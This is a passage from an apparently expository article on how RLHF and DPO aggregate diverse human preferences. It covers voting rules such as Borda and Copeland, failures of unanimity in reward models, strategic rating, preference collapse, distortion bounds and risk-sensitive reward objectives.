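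Procaccia and colleagues tried this on one prompt, "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. The standard method scored descriptions about romance highest on the original dataset, but scored those about art highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted method's average scores for the three topics stayed roughly the same. The experiment shows that the problem can arise with real text and a neural reward model, but the raters were simulated, and the researchers don't claim that clones have this much influence in actual datasets. They note that ordinary answers to such a prompt may not divide so neatly into topics.

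To set the weights, the designer must also decide when two responses count as similar. Halpern and colleagues say the method moves the designer's work from finding duplicates to choosing a measure of distance. Its guarantee covers only near-copies between which raters are almost indifferent. Under the traditional definition, candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. B and C are clones in this sense, because each group ranks A either above both or below both. But everyone prefers B to C, so the guarantee for near-identical responses doesn't apply. Even if B and C had to share half the total weight equally, B would beat A by 0.575 to 0.55.

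### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Training on majority labels instead of individual votes amounts to using the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majority votes they win. Here A beats B and C, and B beats only C, so A comes first. Training on the same raters' individual votes would put B first.

The switch depends on how many people judge each comparison. Suppose a majority label favours A over B with probability q, and A over C with the same probability. A's Borda score is then q and B's is 1 − q/2, so A wins if q exceeds two-thirds. With a random panel of three, q is 64.8% and B wins, but with a panel of five, q is 68.3% and A wins. A developer who goes from three raters to five to reduce noise would therefore also change which answer the model learns to give.

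The Copeland rule always elects the majority winner if there is one, even when extra candidates such as C are added. When majorities produce a consistent ranking of all the responses, the rule reproduces it, a property called pairwise majority consistency. The Borda count fails this test in the three-response example because majorities rank A first and it does not. But the Copeland rule treats a 51–49 vote like a unanimous one, so it discards even the weak evidence about intensity that the Borda count uses. If majorities form a cycle, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the rule produces a tie.

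Perfectly consistent labels also have no finite best fit. If A beats B in every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores grows, so the final gap depends on when training stops or on added penalties. The same is true of DPO, which can keep lowering the probability of the rejected response towards zero at any value of β.

### Unanimous preferences under restricted reward models

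If everyone prefers response a to response b, a reward model that can assign each response any score always ranks a above b. Anyone who prefers b to some third response c also prefers a to c, so a beats every third response at least as often as b does. Since a also wins every direct comparison with b, it has a higher Borda score.

Real reward models can't choose each score freely, because the same parameters have to score every response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such case. A fixed network turns each response into a list of numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. They proved that with the Bradley–Terry loss, and with a broad family of other convex losses, there are cases in which every rater prefers a to b but the best-fitting reward scores b higher. Pairwise majority consistency can fail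 as well. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof but say that it can be corrected and the theorem stands.)

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) illustrates the cause with a small example that has just one rater. Suppose responses have two features, and the rater's utility is the second feature plus half the first.

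| Response | Features | Rater's utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | about 1 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

The rater prefers c to b, but the fitted reward ranks b above c. The squares of the two feature weights must add up to 1, so increasing one weight shrinks the other. Putting nearly all the weight on the first feature widens the reward gap between a and the other two responses, which lowers the loss on two comparisons. The order of b and c hardly affects the loss because their features are almost identical, so the fit with the lowest total loss gets that order wrong.

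Disagreement among raters limits the scores even when training does not explicitly impose such a budget. The data contain votes both for and against the same response, so a large score gap in either direction increases the loss on one side's votes. Disagreement about some comparisons can therefore lead to the wrong order in a comparison on which everyone agrees.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. This can happen with only two features and three raters. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed size. They also found that a weighted-sum reward always respects unanimity if the feature differences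 between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often. If the lengths vary, unanimity can fail, and pairwise majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold. Developers could rescale the differences to equal length, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more.

Changing the aggregation rule is another option. Ge and colleagues showed that using only majority preferences doesn't help, because every such rule that outputs a weighted-sum reward violates unanimity in some cases. Their rule fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order, skipping a response if no weighted-sum reward could place it there without violating a unanimous preference. It satisfies unanimity and majority consistency, but it assumes that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce each rater's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop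 this assumption by adding a correction to each response's score and searching for the smallest total correction that satisfies both properties. The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so they also developed a variant that aims to make the weighted sum correct without them. On a real dataset with separate labels from each rater, the variant's weighted-sum reward violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than a Bradley–Terry fit of the same form.

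These results don't show how often large reward models rank responses against the raters' unanimous preference. The proofs rely on carefully placed responses that are often nearly identical, so ranking them in the wrong order may do little harm. Large groups of raters also rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy consider their results more relevant when the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then be worse than another on every principle and still receive the higher reward.

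### Strategic rating

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference training follows the Borda count, so raters may gain by misreporting their preferences. The three-response example shows how.

| What raters report | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups are honest | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B |
| Group 1 claims to prefer C to B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A |
| Both groups claim to prefer C to B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | C |

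Members of group 1 rate B, the winner when everyone answers honestly, at 5. If they pretend to prefer C to B, A wins instead, and they rate A at 10. This works as long as more than a third of the group lies, which is just over a fifth of all raters.

If group 2 expects this, its best reply is to claim that it also prefers C to B. C then wins, and group 2 gets a response it rates at 7 instead of 1. But both groups actually prefer B to C, so everyone is worse off than if they had all been honest. The reward model can't correct the result, because everyone reports preferring C to B.

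Raters have reason to misreport only if they care about the outcome and have some idea of how others will vote. A contractor who judges unfamiliar prompts for a fixed fee has little reason to do it. The incentive is stronger when feedback comes from the model's users or from organised groups that want to influence its answers on a particular subject. People who can add responses to the pool don't need to lie about their preferences. Group 2 can turn a loss into a win by submitting C. Procaccia and colleagues mention that clone-robust training has the advantage of protecting against deliberate duplication, but their method wouldn't prevent someone from adding a response that is clearly different and slightly worse.

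### Preference collapse

The reward model's ranking determines which responses training favours, and β determines by how much. Suppose that A and B are the only candidates and 60% of raters prefer A. The fitted gap of 0.41 records this split exactly. In the trained policy, the odds of A against B are

starting odds × (votes for A / votes for B)^(1/β)

If A and B start out equally likely and β = 1, the policy chooses A 60% of the time, as the raters did. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the vote ratio of 1.5 to the tenth power, and A's share becomes 98%. At β = 0.02, the policy produces B about once in 640 million responses. A 51–49 split becomes 60–40 at β = 0.1 and 88–12 at β = 0.02.

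This is called preference collapse. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a narrowing of the policy's behaviour that further amplifies majority views, even when the reward supports a wider range of responses. It is a separate problem from the choice of voting rule, because the policy can almost eliminate the minority's answer even if the reward model represents the division among raters perfectly.

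Setting β to 1 preserves the split only if the starting policy is equally likely to produce either response. If it produces A 80% of the time, training on the same 60–40 vote raises A's share to 86%. The KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the starting policy, whose outputs may be quite different from what raters want.

A large β also makes the policy worse on questions where nearly all raters agree. If 95% of raters recognise that one of two responses contains an error, a policy that starts at even odds and trains at β = 1 still gives the wrong response 5% of the time. At β = 0.1 it practically never does. Developers want a small β where the minority vote is a mistake and a large β where it reflects a legitimate difference, but the same β applies to both, and developers can't tell from the score gap which kind of disagreement produced it.

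## What comparisons cannot reveal, and the welfare lost

Comparisons don't record how much better one response is than another, so neither the Borda count nor any other method that relies on them can take this into account. Suppose group 2 in the three-response example rates A at 0 instead of 1. The mean rating of A falls from 6.4 to 6.0, below B's 6.2, so B now has the highest average welfare. If people always pick the response they rate higher, no comparison changes, because group 2 already ranked A last. A method that picks the right response in the first case will therefore pick the same response in the second, where it is wrong.

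### Different populations, same comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that learns from anonymous comparisons and always gives the same output for the same data. Their proof uses two responses, a and b, and populations made up of two equal groups. Response a has a utility of 0 for everyone. Response b has utilities of 3 and −1 for the two groups in the first population, and 1 and −3 in the second. Half of each population prefers b, so comparisons can't distinguish the populations, but the mean utility of b is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Any ranking of the two responses is therefore wrong for one population, and more data doesn't help.

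The proof assumes that people never pick the response they like less. In the Bradley–Terry model they sometimes do, and how often they do so reveals the strength of their preference. A person with a slight preference chooses inconsistently, and a person with a strong one rarely errs. But when people differ, developers see only the average of their choice probabilities, which doesn't determine the average gap in utility because the logistic function isn't a straight line. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the impossibility result to any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with the gap. Halpern and colleagues note one exception, where the probability rises in a straight line with the gap.

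In the three-response example, errors reveal little when choices are sharp. With a choice sharpness of 1 per rating point, lowering group 2's rating of A from 1 to 0 reduces A's win rate against B by 0.02 percentage points. Detecting this would take more than ten million comparisons of the pair. Even then, the same shift could arise if group 1 preferred A to B by 0.06 points less, which would barely affect the means.

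Comparisons can also fail to distinguish indifference from disagreement. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Raters split evenly between the two, as they would if everyone found them equally good. The mean utility is the same, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

Comparisons also don't reveal the level of anyone's utility, which is a problem for objectives other than the mean. If group 2 rated every response 5 points higher, nobody's choices would change. All three means would rise by 2 points, so their order would stay the same. But the response that is best for whichever group fares worse would change from B to A, since A's lower rating would now be 6 and B's would still be 5. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of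 people's utilities avoids this dependence on unobservable levels. They weight everyone equally, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) likewise takes users' mean utility as the target of reward learning.

The mean has a weaker version of the same problem. Choices depend on the utility gap multiplied by the choice sharpness, so a rater who pays close attention looks the same as one who cares a great deal. Comparisons can't test whether it is right to treat the two alike. Shirali and colleagues describe the choice of aggregation as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

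### Distortion

If no method can always find the best response, it matters how far short a method can fall. Gölz and colleagues measure this with distortion, a concept from voting theory. For a given population, they divide the highest average welfare that any policy could achieve by the average welfare of the policy that the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest average welfare, and a distortion of 2 means that it may achieve only half of it.

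In the three-response example, pooled training without a KL penalty picks B, so the ratio is 6.4 / 6.2, or 1.03. In the variant where group 1 rates B at 1 and C at 0, training still picks B, but the ratio rises to 6.4 / 3.8, or 1.68.

When people never make errors, this ratio has no upper limit for a method that picks a single response. Group 1 might care greatly about A while group 2 hardly cares about any response, which would make B almost worthless by comparison, or the reverse might be true. Random error rules out such extreme cases, because people who hardly care would choose almost at random, which would be visible in the win rates. Gölz and colleagues therefore use their model of error-prone raters, with utilities between 0 and 1. On this scale, the sharpness of 1 per point in the ten-point example becomes η = 10.

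They prove that if each rater supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

when there are many candidate responses, even with unlimited data. Game-based training, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in expected votes, attains this bound exactly. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have a higher distortion. Without a KL constraint, the formulas in the paper give the following values.

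| Choice sharpness η | Chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Best possible guarantee | Distortion of RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | between 1.45 and 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

For large η, the best possible guarantee is about η/2, while the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about η and at most about η²/4. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a typical person might choose the worst response over the best one in 1% of comparisons. That corresponds to η = 4.6 and a guarantee of 2.34, which they consider reasonable for a worst case.

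The guarantees get worse as raters become more consistent, because raters' errors are the only evidence of how strongly they feel. But noisy raters help only if there are enough of them, because with finite data the theorem for game-based training subtracts an error term proportional to 1/η.

### Where the bounds come from

If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the utility gap, average win rates would reveal average gaps and a distortion of 1 would be possible. Gölz and colleagues' proof measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. Its slope is ¼ in the middle, where the gap is zero. Between the middle and the point where the gap is largest, its average slope is only

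s = (σ(η) − ½) / η

For each person, the probability of choosing a over b therefore satisfies

σ(η · (u(a) − u(b))) − ½ ≤ η · (¼ · u(a) − s · u(b))

The right-hand side is linear in the two utilities, so the inequality holds after averaging over the population. The averaged inequality relates the observable overall win rate of a against b to the mean utilities, which developers can't observe.

Game-based training produces a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy, including the one with the highest average welfare. For these two policies, the left-hand side of the inequality is at least zero, so s times the best possible welfare is at most ¼ of the trained policy's welfare. The distortion is therefore at most ¼ / s, the bound given above. At η = 5, s is 0.099 and this bound is 2.53.

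The argument for RLHF takes two steps, because a response with the highest Borda score is only sure to win half of its comparisons against a randomly drawn candidate. The first step limits how much better the average candidate can be than the Borda winner, and the second limits how much better the best response can be. Each step contributes a factor of ¼ / s, so the upper bound is the square of the best possible guarantee.

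The proof that no method can do better than ¼ / s uses a population whose comparisons carry no information. Suppose η = 5 and 19.9% of people give response a a utility of 1 and all other responses 0. The remaining 80.1% give a a utility of 0 and all the others 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses a, and the majority chooses it 38% of the time because it only slightly prefers the alternatives, so a wins half of its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. A method therefore cannot tell the responses apart, and when there are many it will almost never pick a, even though a has a mean utility of 0.199 and the others have 0.080.

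The ratio here is 2.48, and weakening the majority's preference further while adjusting the group sizes raises it to 2.53. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's but moves the choice probability only four times as far from 50%.

### When the model's responses differ from those that raters compared

The upper bound for RLHF no longer holds once a KL constraint keeps the policy close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with η. Their construction has three types of response, labelled a, b and c. At η = 10, about one person in 2,200 has a utility of 1 for b and 0 for both a and c. Everyone else has a utility of 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b.

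Almost everyone likes c best, but the starting policy hardly ever produces it and the KL constraint prevents training from changing that. The trained policy can effectively produce only a, with a mean utility of 0.1, or b, with 0.00045. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, though. Because a few raters strongly favor b, it beats c in 0.050% of comparisons, while a does so in 0.035%. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a beats b 73% of the time when raters compare them directly. RLHF then moves almost all the probability to b, whose mean utility is 220 times lower than a's. Game-based training keeps its bound of 5 here because it optimizes for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy within the same KL limit.

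For this to happen, c must appear in comparisons more than 3,000 times as often as either a or b, yet be extremely rare in the policy's own responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential growth, rather than RLHF itself. With clipped rewards, RLHF's distortion is roughly proportional to η · B over a representative range of KL strengths, where B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting policy. A hundredfold mismatch therefore gives a B of only 4.6. If the two frequencies match, the distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible. According to the paper, RLHF therefore doesn't usually break down just because users have different preferences.

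These results give developers a reason to collect comparisons of responses that the starting policy would produce. Online methods that sample from the policy come close to this, at least early in training. Responses from other models, such as the 24 used for Apertus's offline training, could differ more from the starting policy's own.

Distortion also depends on how developers pair responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited at any value of η. Pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's is one form of dependent sampling, though the theorem doesn't imply that this scheme is harmful. The researchers raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare responses from two anonymous models. It ranks models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry score to each,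 and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

A distortion bound describes the least favourable population, which may be nothing like the actual one, so it doesn't predict how much welfare a method loses on real prompts. A lower distortion doesn't guarantee a better result for a given population either. In the three-response example, game-based training picks A, the majority winner, while RLHF without a KL penalty picks B. A is the better choice if group 2 rates it at 1, but B is better if group 2 rates A at 0.

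Ratios can also make small losses look large. In the example with a ratio of 220, the loss is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every response would change no one's choices, but it would reduce the ratio to 1.1. The most extreme ratios arise when the method's policy gives people almost no utility on average, so these ratios depend on the choice of zero point for the scale.

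Shirali and colleagues provide some evidence about more ordinary cases from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They treated the possible answers as candidates, estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each one, and calculated whether the Borda ranking could change if some answers appeared in comparisons more often than others. The ranking could change for 20% of the questions, and the top answer could change for 9%. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

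So the composition of the data affects a minority of questions, but modest changes to it are enough to affect them. The study didn't measure the resulting loss of welfare. It also inferred people's utilities using an assumed model of how they choose, and survey answers differ from chatbot responses in many ways.

### Asking raters for more

The strongest impossibility results apply when each rater supplies one anonymous comparison. Even one more comparison from the same person can help. In the example where all the data looked like coin flips, suppose each rater compares a with two different alternatives. Minority raters choose a both times in 99% of cases and majority raters in 14%, so a wins both comparisons 31% of the time, whereas any other response would win both of its comparisons 25% of the time. A method that knows which comparisons came from the same person can therefore identify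 a. For this reason, Gölz and colleagues prove their lower bound for multiple comparisons only for methods that rarely pick a response that loses to every other response by majority vote.

Halpern and colleagues describe two more general results, one from a paper by Chidambaram and colleagues subtitled *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, which studied raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and one from a 2026 paper by Ge and colleagues, which studied raters who never make errors. Both assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the response. If each person makes only one comparison, it is impossible to tell which of two responses is better under an egalitarian objective. Two comparisons per person are enough, under mild further conditions, for developers to infer how the different types of preference are distributed in the population, and so to optimise any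 measure of welfare they choose.

The guarantee relies on the assumption that utilities depend on a few shared features, and real preferences may not satisfy this assumption. In the three-response example with error-free raters, group 2's rating of A could be 1 or 0 however many comparisons each person made. But under the assumption, a person's choices among other responses provide information about the weights they put on the same features.

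Developers could also ask raters to pick the best of three responses. Halpern and colleagues credit Cherapanamjeri and colleagues with showing that such choices reveal the distribution of utilities almost completely, again under structural conditions. This would not require a large change in data collection, since InstructGPT's raters already ranked several responses at a time, though the standard loss treats comparisons from the same ranking as independent.

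Response times could also help estimate the strength of preferences, and developers can record them without asking raters to do anything extra. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Echenique and colleagues on this approach. The idea is that people take longer to decide when two options are close in value. With text, reading time would complicate the estimate, since a rater may be slow because the responses are long or difficult.

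Asking for numerical ratings is the most direct approach, but people may use the scale differently, and the inconsistent scores in PRISM show that individual ratings can be unreliable.

### Using rater information in DPO

Linked comparisons are useful only if the training method takes advantage of them. Shirali and colleagues studied how to do this in direct alignment, the family of methods to which DPO belongs. They start from the error that DPO makes when people differ. DPO treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of a person with average utilities. A closer approximation is

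average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(mean gap) + ½ · σ″(mean gap) · variance of the gap across people

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. It is negative when the mean gap is positive, so disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50%. DPO omits this term and therefore tends to underestimate the mean advantage of a response that people value very differently.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard estimator, meaning one that minimises an average loss over the data, can estimate the variance from anonymous comparisons. Knowing that two comparisons came from the same person is enough. They train a separate model on such pairs to predict how often one person would make both choices. Given the same comparison twice, the model estimates how often a rater would choose *a* both times. Subtracting the square of *a*'s overall win rate gives the variance of the choice probability, which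 they convert into the variance of the utility gap. Raters don't have to judge anything twice, because the model generalises from pairs of different comparisons.

The researchers tested this corrected DPO in a simulation with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three equally common types of user. Standard DPO favoured a compromise between the types, although other responses had higher mean utility. The correction made the policy favour those responses, and making it stronger than the theory prescribes worked even better. It is still an approximation. The second derivative is zero when the mean gap is zero, so a pair that splits evenly can still look like a tie, as in the coin-flip example.

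With more information, DPO can find the policy that is best for average welfare. Suppose that a panel with one member of each user type judges every comparison, and that all types are equally common. Shirali and colleagues' method keeps only unanimous verdicts. If the panel has n members, the probability that all of them choose a, divided by the probability that all of them choose b, is

exp(sum of the n utility gaps) = exp(n · mean gap)

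The loss is therefore the usual DPO loss with the policy's implicit reward gap multiplied by n. With enough data, the fitted gap equals the mean gap. Keeping only unanimous verdicts from random panels, as described earlier, exaggerates the larger group's lead. This method avoids that because every panel has the same composition and the loss corrects for panel size.

In the three-response example, a panel of three people from group 1 and two from group 2 would represent the population. With a choice sharpness of 1 per rating point, the panel's rating gaps between A and B add up to 3 · 5 − 2 · 7 = 1. Dividing by 5 gives 0.2, the difference between the mean ratings of 6.4 and 6.2. If group 2 rated A at 0, the result would be −0.2, so the method would correctly switch to B. But all five panel members would agree on this comparison only about once in 900,000 attempts.

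Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types of user, any loss that leads to the best policy given enough data must ignore every comparison on which the panel disagrees. This result holds for losses that depend on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and starting policies. Developers who use direct alignment therefore have to choose between a method that converges to the best policy and one that uses all their data.

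The researchers also tested the unanimous-verdict method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, and measured how often the trained model ordered two responses by their true mean utility. The method raised this rate from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a separate reward model. But the researchers generated new choices from the simulated users until all three agreed on each pair, so they discarded no pairs. Real raters can't keep answering until they agree, so the method would have had much less data with them.

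Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical alternative when developers can identify the types. Developers can train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the result to relabel the comparisons for ordinary DPO. This lets them use all the data and still aim for average welfare, but they have to train and store a model for every type.

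## Penalising responses that divide people

An average rating can hide that a response suits some people well and others badly. Risk-sensitive objectives also account for the spread of the ratings, so a response scores lower if part of the population rates it very low. Their formulas come largely from finance, where an investor may accept a lower average return to reduce the chance of a large loss. In preference training, the loss falls on the people who dislike the response the model has learned to give.

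### Learning a spread from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. In the simpler version, this is a normal curve with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). The predicted chance that a rater chooses response a over response b is the chance that a random score from a's curve exceeds one from b's. If the rater chose a, the loss is

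−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A large spread pulls the prediction towards 50%, so the model can account for a split vote without giving the two responses similar means. A categorical version replaces the normal curve with a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, which allows it to represent separate clusters of opinion.

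No set of single scores fits the votes in the three-response example, but a mean-and-variance model can fit them as closely as we like. For instance, A could have a mean of 0.253 and a standard deviation of 1, while B and C have means of 0.001 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.0001. The means are then in the right order, and A's larger standard deviation marks it as the divisive response.

The fitted distributions also provide a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset:

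r² = variance of the mean scores across responses / (that variance + average variance within a response's distribution)

If r² is 1, the responses account for all the variation in scores. With the actual ratings in the three-response example, r² is only 0.03, because the two groups disagree far more about A than the three means differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the measure on the public dataset that mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the conflict between the two instructions, but r² values are comparable only within one type of model, because 0.53 came from the combined data in the first and from the harmlessness data alone in the second.

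The researchers then used the spread to make the reward models more cautious. They collected pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The cautious versions scored each response by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution, the value that 99% of it lies above. For a normal curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations.

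| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Scores the harmful response higher | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, lower quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, lower quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

A harmful answer to a jailbreak is often helpful in the narrow sense that it does what the user asked. It therefore resembles answers that raters preferred when judging helpfulness and rejected when judging harmlessness, so its scores have a wide spread and a low bottom percentile. The quantile rule roughly halved the standard model's error rate but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. A model trained only on harmlessness data had an even lower error rate, 3.7%, but judged helpfulness no better than chance.

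The distributional models did worse than the standard one until the researchers applied the quantile rule, so the benefit came from the cautious scoring rather than from predicting a distribution. The researchers tested only how reward models rank pairs of responses, and didn't train a chatbot on the cautious scores. The conflict came from two sets of instructions, which is a simpler case than a population with many different tastes.

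### What comparisons reveal about the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone don't determine the scale of a mean-and-variance model. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Responses can still be ranked by the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, because rescaling changes every score in the same proportion. But raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the scale could differ from prompt to prompt. A larger fitted standard deviation is therefore weak evidence that one prompt is more controversial than another.

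Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of people who place the response above each threshold. Then

standard deviation = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = low threshold + z₁ · standard deviation

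If 90% of people would rate a response above 4 and 30% would rate it above 7, its mean rating is 6.1 and its standard deviation is 1.7. The paper reports that this approach improved both the reward models and the policies trained on them on four datasets with divided raters. The preference datasets lacked such labels, so the researchers used other reward models and language-model judges, rather than people, to generate the labels that set the scale of the spread.

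The formula also assumes that the distribution of opinions has a single peak. For response A in the example, 60% of people are above both thresholds, so z₁ equals z₂ and the standard deviation would be infinite. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human disagreement often forms clusters or opposite poles instead of small variations around a mean. It describes a reward model whose output can have several peaks, and finds that this happens more often on examples where people disagree more.

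Another assumption is that the scores of two responses vary independently. In the example, people who rate B highly also rate C highly, which is why B always beats C even though both ratings vary. Because the model fitted above assumes independence, it matched those wins by shrinking the spreads of B and C almost to zero, when their true standard deviations are a third of A's. Asking raters for the best of three responses would help too, because *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that such choices are enough to identify how the scores vary together.

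### Three ways to penalise spread

If many people have rated a response on a common scale, the simplest penalty is to subtract k times the standard deviation of the ratings from their mean.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes, where a stated fraction of all outcomes counts as the worst. For people's ratings, CVaR at 50% is the average rating from the least satisfied half. As the fraction shrinks, CVaR approaches the lowest rating.

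The entropic value counts everyone but gives low ratings extra weight:

V(y) = −(1/γ) · log( average over people of exp(−γ · u(y)) )

where u(y) is a person's rating and γ is the risk aversion. It approaches the mean as γ falls to zero and the lowest rating as γ grows. For small γ, it is roughly the mean minus γ/2 times the variance.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.40 | 6.20 | 5.20 |
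| Mean minus half a standard deviation | 4.20 | 5.47 | 4.47 |
| CVaR at 50% | 2.80 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Entropic value, γ = 0.1 | 5.40 | 6.09 | 5.09 |
| Entropic value, γ = 1 | 1.92 | 5.48 | 4.48 |

Every penalty selects B. Because the means of A and B are close, it takes very little risk aversion to favour B: any k above 0.07, any γ above 0.023, or a CVaR that leaves out more than the most satisfied tenth of the population. The Borda count also selects B, but for a different reason. In the variant where group 1 rates B at 1 and C at 0, the Borda count still selects B, while the entropic value selects A at every level of risk aversion.

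Unlike the other two measures, the standard deviation has the defect of treating an unusually high rating as a risk. Suppose everyone rates one response at 6, while 60% of people rate another at 6 and the other 40% rate it at 10. Nobody prefers the first response, but the mean minus one standard deviation is 6.0 for the first and 5.6 for the second. CVaR and the entropic value never fall when someone's rating rises, so they can't penalise a response for pleasing some people more.

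### The entropic value as a worst case

The entropic value also equals a worst-case mean, which is the kind of quantity that a distributionally robust objective maximises. This is a classical result, and Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply it to ratings. Let p be the distribution of people who gave ratings. An imaginary adversary may replace it with any other distribution q over the same people to make the average rating as low as possible, but pays a price for moving away from p. The robust mean is the minimum over q of

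average of u under q + (1/γ) · KL(q ‖ p)

To find the minimum, define a distribution q† that gives more weight to people with low ratings:

q†(i) = p(i) · exp(−γ · uᵢ) / M, where M is the average of exp(−γ · u) under p

Taking logarithms gives log(q/p) = log(q/q†) − γ · u − log M. Averaging both sides under q and dividing by γ turns the robust objective into

(1/γ) · KL(q ‖ q†) − (1/γ) · log M

The KL term is never negative and is zero when q = q†. The minimum is therefore −(1/γ) · log M, the entropic value.

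For response A at γ = 0.1, the adversary raises group 2's share of the population from 40% to 62%. This lowers the mean rating to 4.41, and the penalty on the adversary for changing the shares adds back 0.99, which gives 5.40. For B, the adversary raises group 1's share from 60% to 67%, which gives a mean of 5.99 and a penalty of 0.10. A developer who fears that the raters don't represent the eventual users therefore has a reason to use the entropic value, even without special concern for dissatisfied people.

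Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the same formula for a reward model that is unsure of its scores. The risk aversion γ is 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. They show that several existing ways of combining reward models, including taking their mean or minimum, are limits or approximations of this formula. If the distribution described differences between people instead of the model's uncertainty, a β of 0.1 per rating point would mean a γ of 10. The entropic values of A and B would then be 1.09 and 5.05, almost exactly their lowest ratings.

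The entropic value also depends on the level of each person's ratings, which comparisons don't reveal. If group 2 rated all three responses 5 points higher, the entropic value at γ = 0.1 would be 8.20 for A and 7.49 for B, so A would win. The unit of the ratings matters too, since doubling all the ratings has the same effect on the choice as doubling γ.

### DARC

Zou and colleagues apply the entropic value when the model answers a prompt, without retraining the model. The model writes a pool of candidate responses (16 in their automated tests), and their method, DARC, selects one. The usual method, best-of-K, picks the candidate with the highest estimated mean score. DARC instead estimates each candidate's entropic value from several scores, then uses one of three rules to choose a response.

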